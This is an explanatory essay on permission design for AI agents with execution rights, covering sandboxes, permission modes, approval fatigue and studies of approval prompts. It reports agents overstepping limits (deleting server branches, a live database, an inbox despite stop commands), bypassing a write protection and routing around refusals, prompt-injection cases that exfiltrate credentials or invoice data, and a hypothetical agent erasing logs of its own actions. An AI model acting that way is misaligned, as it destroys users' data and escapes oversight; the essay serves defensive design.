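# Permission Design for AI Agents with Broad Execution Rights

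## What an agent with execution rights can do, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action, until the task is complete. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A chatbot can only answer with text, but an agent can change a file, start a program, send an email or place an order. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are the most common kind. Others, such as the open-source OpenClaw, work across a person's mail, calendar and files.

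These actions take effect only because the agent has rights: it can use someone's computer account, stored logins to online services, and sometimes a means of payment. Permission design means deciding which rights an agent gets, which actions need a person's consent first, and what stops an action that should not happen.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up my old branches". In the version-control program git, a branch is a named line of changes to a project. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a shared server alongside colleagues' branches.

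The harness, the ordinary program around the model, puts the request at the end of a longer text that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and project notes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call is a command that lists the branches. The harness checks the call against its settings, runs it and appends the output to the text. The model then receives the whole text again and produces its next call. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. In pseudocode by Pirch and colleagues, a message list grows with each model output and tool result until the model signals completion or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

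Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent handling almost exactly this request, in an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a name pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. The other checks could not have caught this, because the harness checks whether its settings permit the command and the server checks whether the account may delete branches. The account has that permission because programmers sometimes need it. Only the model interprets the words "my" and "old", so the other checks can work as designed even if it gets them wrong.

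The deletion went through the shell, the text interface from which a user starts programs. An operating system decides what a program may do largely based on which account started it. The user launches the harness, so the harness and every command it starts run under the user's account. Anthropic writes in the Claude Code documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes emptying the home folder, reading saved passwords, and using any login the account has stored for a remote service.

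A harness cannot easily limit what an agent does through a shell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, explains why. The harness's own developers write its built-in tools for reading and editing, so those tools can check every path. A shell command starts somebody else's program, and the harness sees the text of the command but not its effects. An agent can therefore use the shell to bypass a rule that covers only the built-in tools, and this gap figures in 77 of the reports. Small mistakes in a shell can also do serious damage. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, the shell's abbreviation for the home directory, and deleted the home directory. Speed makes the damage worse. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays an allegation that Claude Code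 deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

### Terms for the limits

A permission mode is the harness setting that determines which actions an agent can take without asking the user. Products offer several modes, from asking about every edit to never asking. When the user's approval is needed, the harness shows an approval prompt. For a shell command, Claude Code shows the command with a short description, and the user can allow it once, allow it from then on, or refuse.

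The idea dates back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. The paper also gave the principle of least privilege its standard form: every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder saw its main purpose as limiting the damage from accidents and errors, which suits agents well. For the branch request, the principle would let the agent delete the programmer's own local branches but nothing on the server.

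An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. The request itself has little effect on the blast radius, so even a trivial task can have an enormous one if the agent has broad access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly deleted a finished season from it. A sandbox reduces the blast radius by limiting which files, network resources and processes the agent's commands can reach, and these limits are enforced outside the model.

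### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeager help, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An agent gives overeager help when it understands the user's goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve of. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The user had asked the agent only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

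*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines overeager actions in terms of *A*, the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either changes something (files, processes, network connections, git's records) or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. This is hard to apply because nobody writes *A* down. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is an old-looking backup holding the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup. Read literally, the definition would also cover actions caused by a mistake or an attack. The broader term is overreach, which means any action beyond what the user authorised, whatever the cause.

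An honest mistake is an error about the facts, typically about what a thing is or who else depends on it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, hoping it will follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address.

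A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no example, and when it introduced auto mode it wrote that it did not see such behavior in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment. A hypothetical example is an agent that is asked to shorten a log file and deletes only the entries that record its own earlier actions.

Among the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues count 130 in which the model took a wrong action and 21 that involve prompt injection. People post what startles them, so these counts are a poor guide to how often either problem occurs in ordinary use. In deliberate tests, *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks, but its scenarios were built to bring it out. Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions towards a tempting situation and scored three models between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.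 Roughly seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. Most sessions therefore go fine, but designers still have to plan for those that don't.

The causes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Anthropic classifies the branch deletion as overeagerness but also calls it a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds more like a mistake. The same delete command could also have come from a hostile note in the project's files. This matters less to the person setting up the agent, because a protection that blocks the action works whatever the cause. If the agent's login cannot delete branches on the server, the branches survive whichever of the four causes is behind the command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same point about credentials, which cannot leak from the sandbox if they never enter it, whatever prompted the attempt.

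Protections aimed at a single cause do not cover the others. A filter that looks for injected instructions in web pages does nothing about an overeager model, and labelling a test database clearly prevents mistakes but does not slow an attacker. The list of four also leaves out harmful instructions that come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that, among routine steps, told the agent to send out stored cloud credentials. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, checks that compare an action with the user's wishes could not catch it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have worked.

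### Three places where a protection can act

A protection can sit in the model, in the harness, or in the operating system or remote service that finally carries out the action.

Protections in the model consist of its training and the text it receives: the developer's standing instructions, the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code), and the user's messages. They make a harmful tool call less likely but, according to Anthropic, don't change what the agent is able to do.

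Before a tool call runs, the harness can refuse it, ask the user for approval, or pass it to a second model for review. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules rather than the model, so no prompt can loosen them. But command rules match text, so they can miss the same program when it is started in a different form. The harness also often shares its privileges with the agent it restricts. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file access check ran at the same privilege level as the processing of untrusted input.

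An operating system can deny a process access to a file regardless of the command used, and a git server can likewise refuse to delete a protected branch. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and everything they start. The sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files, so someone who wants to keep a folder private has to block access in both the permission rules and the sandbox.

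Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the design to two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Operating system boundaries settle the first, and the harness handles the second. Controls further from the model have less information about what the user wants. A server can reliably refuse an operation, but it has no record of which branches the programmer considers old. Only the model has read the request, and it can't guarantee that a limit will hold.

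The harness alone can greatly change how often an agent is overeager. Qu and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several agent products on the same kind of harmless task, and between 1.1% and 27.7% of its runs were overeager, depending on the product. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The products also differ in their standing instructions and tools, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

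### Why "ask before deleting" is not a boundary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked on a small practice inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing how she watched the agent "speedrun deleting" the inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that it kept going despite repeated commands to stop.

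An instruction of this kind is text in the message list that the model reads with everything else. It influences the next tool call, but the harness does not check the call against it. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed the user's instruction and 38 in which the agent ignored one. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it cannot follow one that has been removed. Injected text can also override an instruction that is still present. A typed order to stop has the same weakness because it is also a message to the model, whereas pressing the Escape key in Claude Code makes the harness cancel the running call.

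Instructions still help. When Qu and colleagues removed the block stating the agent's permissions from their test prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Lim and Neo tested what happens when an agent must change a file that turns out to be write-protected. With an explicit prohibition in the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection altogether, but Kimi K3 kept doing it. Nobody could have predicted from the prohibition's wording which model would disregard it. A harness rule that holds every deletion until the user answers, or a mail login without the right to delete, would have enforced Yue's request.

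### Usefulness and blast radius

Taking rights away from an agent limits the damage it can do, but also removes the abilities people want agents for. When Claude runs code inside Anthropic's chat product, it does so in a temporary container on the company's servers, without access to the user's files. That code can do very little damage, but it also cannot repair a project on the user's laptop. Claude Code can, because it has access to the user's files and shell.

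Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, and reports that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while the potential damage keeps growing with access. The expected loss can easily rise even as failures become less likely. If the chance of a failure halves but new access allows ten times the harm, the expected loss is five times what it was. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and its developers get more done with it. Similarly, an agent without the right to delete branches on the server could not have caused the branch incident, but it would need that right to help a programmer who did want them deleted there.

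## How users come to grant broad rights

In most set-ups, the user decides how much access an agent gets by choosing a permission mode, writing rules and answering prompts. Few people plan to give an agent broad access to their computer. They usually grant it through a series of steps that each save a little time, and since August 2026 some Claude Code users have granted it by not changing their settings.

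### The permission modes on offer

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that Codex combines. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Users mostly encounter these settings in preset combinations. In the table, "workspace" means the project folder the agent is working in.

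| Product | Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reading files |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands (including deletion) inside the workspace |
| Claude Code | Plan | Reading, and commands that an automatic reviewer allows; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code | Auto | Everything the automatic reviewer does not block |
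| Claude Code | Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
| Codex | Read-only | Reading files |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands inside the workspace, without network access |
| Codex | Auto-review | The same, plus whatever requests to go further an automatic reviewer allows |
| Codex | Full access | Everything, with no sandbox |

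Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, so it doesn't ask for approval for ordinary work in the project folder. It asks when a command needs the network or a file outside that folder. OpenAI points out that auto-review changes who answers these requests but leaves the sandbox as it was. In Claude Code, the mode determines only whether Claude asks, and users have to turn on a sandbox separately. "Auto" therefore covers much more in Claude Code than in Codex. Without a sandbox, the automatic reviewer may be the only check on an action that the user's account permits.

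Bypass mode keeps a few checks. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and Claude Code asks before deleting a critical location such as the home directory, though users can turn off this prompt. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. According to Anthropic's latest documentation, from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan. Scripted runs and sessions with a model that doesn't support auto mode still start in Manual mode. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another mode keep it. The settings file still calls Manual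 mode `default`, so entering that value selects Manual mode, not auto mode.

In the Codex desktop app, users must enable Auto-review or Full access in the settings before the mode appears in the menu, and must then select it to use it.

### Habitual approval

In Manual mode, most edits and commands wait for the user's approval. Anthropic reported from Claude Code telemetry that users accepted roughly 93% of approval prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. It noticed the problem within weeks of Claude Code's release.

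A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user with an approval prompt. The automatic reviewer refused seven. If it was about right, a perfectly attentive person would also have accepted 99% of those prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users can push back, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

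Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task in a prepared environment, and knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

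The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so asking less often would not by itself solve most of the problem. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, a refusal rate this low suggests that requiring a person's approval is not a strong safeguard.

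### Rules that only accumulate

When a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the harness stores a rule that allows similar actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. It describes permissions in such products as widening with every "always allow" click, with no principled way to narrow them again. Permissions widen because users fix a rule that is too narrow as soon as it interrupts them, but have no reason to revisit one that is too wide until it permits something harmful.

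Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have a blanket rule for a language interpreter, such as one allowing any command that begins with "python". It is unclear whether these last two figures are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they cover only those who wrote rules, almost a quarter of active users had given the agent nearly unrestricted use of the shell.

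A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows nearly anything the account can do. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives, and those instructions can delete files or send data over the network. The rule looks narrower than it is because it names only one program. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule, which in Codex lets the commands run outside the sandbox. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

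OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to name the exact task, such as the command that runs a project's tests, because a broad rule often removes the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules in auto mode but restores them when the user switches to another mode.

Users may also switch to a broader permission mode for the rest of the session when they think they are answering a question about one piece of work. When Claude Code presents a plan, one of the answers approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode, or to bypass mode if the user started the session with bypass mode enabled. In Manual mode, a prompt about a single shell command can include an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode.

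The last step users take is to bypass permission checks entirely. In June 2026, before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues treat full bypass as a consequence of strict settings. A user tired of being stopped for a mundane network request switches to Full access, writes an overly broad rule, or approves commands without understanding them. Anthropic likewise named two ways out of approval fatigue before auto mode existed. Users could set up a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each new capability, or use a flag that skips all permission checks, which is less work.

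Asking users to approve every action by default can leave them less protected than asking them to approve fewer. A sandbox can eliminate many approval prompts while still limiting what an agent can do. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that let commands write inside the workspace but blocked their network access, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

### How experience changes supervision

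Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, according to Anthropic's usage data, but they also interrupt the agent more often during its work. They have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This saves time and may be sensible for reversible work, but it depends on the user noticing the mistake before the damage is complete. An agent that deletes hundreds of files a second, as one allegedly did, leaves no time for that. Anthropic adds that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands, and harder still when a user runs several agents at once.

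Supervision of this kind also assumes that the user can understand what the agent is doing. Anthropic decided that users of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, should not have to judge shell commands, so Cowork relies on a boundary that is always on and needs no decision from them.

### What practitioners weigh

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they decide which rights to grant an agent. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

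Participants repeatedly considered how risky an action was and how far it reached, whether it fit the task, how familiar the agent was, and where it was running. Of the participants, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more willing when the agent ran in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when its scope was clearly bounded. But 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing when the request did not fit the task. Many would never grant administrator rights (56.1%) or access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%).

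Two of these answers conflict, because reading files that contain passwords or private letters is also read-only access. A harness that lets the agent read without asking, as Claude Code does in Manual mode, satisfies the first preference but violates the second unless someone has marked the sensitive files. People judge a request by what it would access, but permission settings often classify it by the kind of operation.

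Users' attention to requests varied with circumstances. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a situation with three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything." These accounts are self-reported, from a sample recruited through contacts and social media, and probably overstate how careful the respondents are. Anthropic's testers, whose behaviour was recorded, did much worse than 47.7% careful reading would suggest, though the two groups faced different tasks.

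Salerno and colleagues warn that a product that learns a user's preferences from past answers can create a standing permission from inattentive clicks. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or in a hurry, so those clicks may not reflect a settled preference.

### Yan's experiment with standing rules

If people approve requests too readily in the middle of a task, letting them decide once, calmly, beforehand seems a natural remedy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

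Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting the inbox and calendar in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon, and tidying up the travel plans in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions, none of which had real consequences. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every action appeared in the same plain language under every permission design.

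Yan compared three designs:

- In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the 44 participants, including all seven cases of overreach. It could not block anything, so this was a filter in front of the user and differs from auto mode in Claude Code.
- In the third, 35 people first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were to do it automatically, to ask first, or never to do it. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

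People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 40% on average, compared with 59.6% for those who approved each action and 53.9% for those with the model's filter. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with the filter, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The required actions nearly always went through in all three designs.

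Of the 140 rules the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision until the agent was about to act. Only 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. The seven overreach actions made 245 cases across the 35 participants. "Ask" rules produced prompts in 199 of these, and participants approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 cases of overreach were executed, 90% of them approved by a participant at the moment of action.

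The rules also saved little effort. Participants who had written rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who approved everything, but five of the seven saved prompts came from actions that no rule covered, and the rules settled only about two actions per person. Yan found no reliable saving after counting the time spent writing the rules.

It is less clear why participants with rules approved so much more often once a prompt appeared. The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action.

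| Overreach action | Approve each action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
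| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Selection explains part of the difference. Someone who chose "never" for private information never saw a prompt about private messages, so the most cautious people are missing from the last column. But selection cannot explain all of it, because "never" rules blocked only 31 cases. If users had seen a prompt for each of those and refused, the approval rate would still have been 58%. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already protected themselves and treat whatever comes through as vetted, though Yan's data cannot confirm this. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not reflect how much got through.

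Private information is the most telling category because everything the assistant tried there was overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked it all without hindering the day's tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They did not know what the day would involve, so keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. Earlier intentions did not hold up well either. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the session that the assistant should never do something like this, but then set the category to "ask" and was prompted to approve the action, which they did in 24 of those cases.

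A person who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, which suggests that they found it helpful. Yan measured actions against the original request, and an approved action that goes beyond the request need not be harmful. The study also covered a single scripted day with nobody's money or messages at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the first 94 people alone gave a similar result. The study still shows fairly convincingly that "ask" only postpones the decision. A user who wants a limit has to choose "never", or a narrower rule that settles the matter in advance.

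### Designing an approval prompt

Users will always have to make some decisions themselves, so the design of the permission prompt matters. The usual advice is to ask rarely, to show what an action would do as well as the command, and to show the combined effect of the earlier steps. The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

The case for asking rarely rests on the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers and on a simulation. In Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a guard scores 125 coding-agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

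r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

This reviewer makes no errors for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With C set to 25, the reviewer is right half the time by the fiftieth review. At that setting, the best policy sends 64% of the actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer tires before reaching many of them.

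The simulation had no human participants, and, as Turan says, its result follows from the assumed fatigue. Its numbers should not guide anyone's settings. It assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas testers caught 17%, and its policy still asks about 64% of actions, which is not rare. In Yan's results, participants with about ten prompts did not block more overreach than those with 18, although an 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter. Fewer prompts probably help in long sessions, but they don't by themselves make people better at judging what they see.

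Designers must also decide where to place the remaining questions. Salerno and colleagues report an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to a single confirmation at the end, since one early error can spoil everything after it. Their preference is little evidence of how many mistakes they caught.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the content of the prompt. It starts from a case where an ordinary prompt cannot reveal the problem. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. When the agent later asks to send the report to the auditor, the request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file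 name is unremarkable. It is forbidden only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs, 20 people to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
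| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth design quotes the user's restriction word for word and lists the pending action from a monitor's record rather than the agent's description. A statement above the buttons connects the history to the request by explaining that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Each part of the statement links to the event behind it so the reviewer can check it. The prompt leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

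Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. The further gain from stating the consequence instead of showing a log is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence statement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the two formats did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each. The consequence statement was also faster than the log, which is a reasonable basis for adopting it even if it doesn't catch more violations.

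Two conditions made the reviewers' task easier in the test than in real use. Half the requests were unsafe, whereas in real use nearly all are harmless and people stop checking them. The consequence statements were also always correct, but in a separate test without participants, the monitor that would have to produce them detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts a confidently worded statement could easily approve one of the 13 violations the monitor missed.

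A better prompt also takes longer to read, which is the practical reason to show it rarely. At 33 seconds each, the 720 prompts in OpenAI's snapshot would take more than six and a half hours. A designer can ask for that much attention on only a few decisions, so the sandbox and fixed rules have to handle the rest. Plain wording does not replace these controls. Yan's participants saw every action in everyday language, with the amount or recipient, but those who had to approve each one still let through 40% of the overreach.

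Other proposals have not been tested. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, examples of what it would send back to them. Yan also suggests using repeated answers to offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would need to confirm these narrower rules, because a run of approvals may mean little.

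Refusals also need to be designed. After one practitioner denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and found another way to continue. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route did what the refusals were meant to prevent. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For the second kind of refusal to be dependable, the harness would have to enforce it as a rule, not just pass it to the model as a message.

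## Deciding which harms to guard against first

A person can judge only a few of an agent's actions carefully, so whoever sets up the agent has to choose which ones. The choice depends on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it affects people not involved in the task.

### Size, reversibility and outsiders

These three measures vary independently. Deleting a shopping list that has no backup is irreversible but does almost no harm. Switching off a clinic's booking system for an afternoon is easy to reverse, but patients miss appointments in the meantime. An email with the wrong meeting time is a nuisance if it goes to one colleague and a much bigger problem if it goes to 4,000 customers.

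A designer judging the size of a harm should start from the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do, because the expected outcome is nearly always fine. Deleting old branches, for example, is usually harmless, but at worst it destroys a month of a colleague's work.

Effects on outsiders need separate attention because outsiders have no control over the agent. The user chose to run it, sees its prompts and can stop it, while a colleague or customer affected by it may not know it exists.

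### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for an agent's tool calls. The examples in the table are tools they tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Showing which changes will go into the next git commit (a recorded version of the project) | Act |
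| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Making a git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again, sometimes leaving a harmless trace | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the selection of changes for the next commit, which can lose a partly selected version of a file | Ask every time |
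| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Overwriting database records with a command that takes effect at once | Never without explicit authorisation |

For a personal assistant, the equivalents might be reading a calendar (R0), editing a private draft that has a version history (R1), booking a hotel with a small cancellation fee (R2), changing who can open a shared folder (R3), and sending a customer's details to a stranger (R4).

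An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent already has the right to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If the agent cannot write to the database, a log of old values meets only the first condition. An unclassified tool counts as R4. Saving a copy beforehand can move some actions to a lower class, but it cannot do so for a disclosure.

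Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 tools that agents can connect to. They labeled 62.1% of them R0, meaning the tool changes nothing. Among the 203 tools that do change something, the most common label was R4, for irreversible changes, which they gave to 115.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1, which lets an agent change things without asking, kept that label. This review cannot establish which ratings are right, but it shows that R1 is the hardest label to defend. Even the git commit in the table has an exception. If the agent commits partway through merging two branches, the documented undo loses git's record of the unfinished merge.

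*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and differs from Waghmare and Sufi on email. It classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Each view fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the leak of a salary list. A harness that has only the name of the mail tool cannot distinguish these cases, so the stricter class is the safer default.

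Zhai and colleagues also argue that better planning cannot remove the harm from an irreversible step, because no planner can unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. After that, what anyone can repair depends only on the available tools. A better model can greatly reduce the total loss by taking the wrong step less often, but it cannot help a person whose data has already leaked.

### Average losses and ruin

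Suppose a firm's agent makes two kinds of mistake. Once in 200 actions it orders the wrong item and wastes $20. Once in 100,000 actions it causes a loss of $5 million. The average losses per action are

$20 × 1/200 = $0.10

$5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $50.

The rare mistake costs 500 times as much on average as the wrong orders, but the firm will see about 500 wrong orders, worth $10,000 in all, for every large loss. If it designs its protections around the mistakes it has seen, it will guard against wrong orders and neglect the more costly mistake.

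Even $50 understates the danger to a firm that cannot survive the large loss. Suppose the firm has $1 million in reserve and spends what it earns. Its agent carries out 10,000 actions a year, each saving $60 of work. On average the firm gains $9.90 per action, or almost $100,000 a year, so the agent looks worthwhile. But the chance of at least one large loss within a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%,

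and over ten years it is about 63%. The $9.90 would be a fair description of thousands of such firms that shared their gains and losses. A single firm does much better than that until the large loss comes, and then it goes bankrupt and earns nothing from the good years that would have followed.

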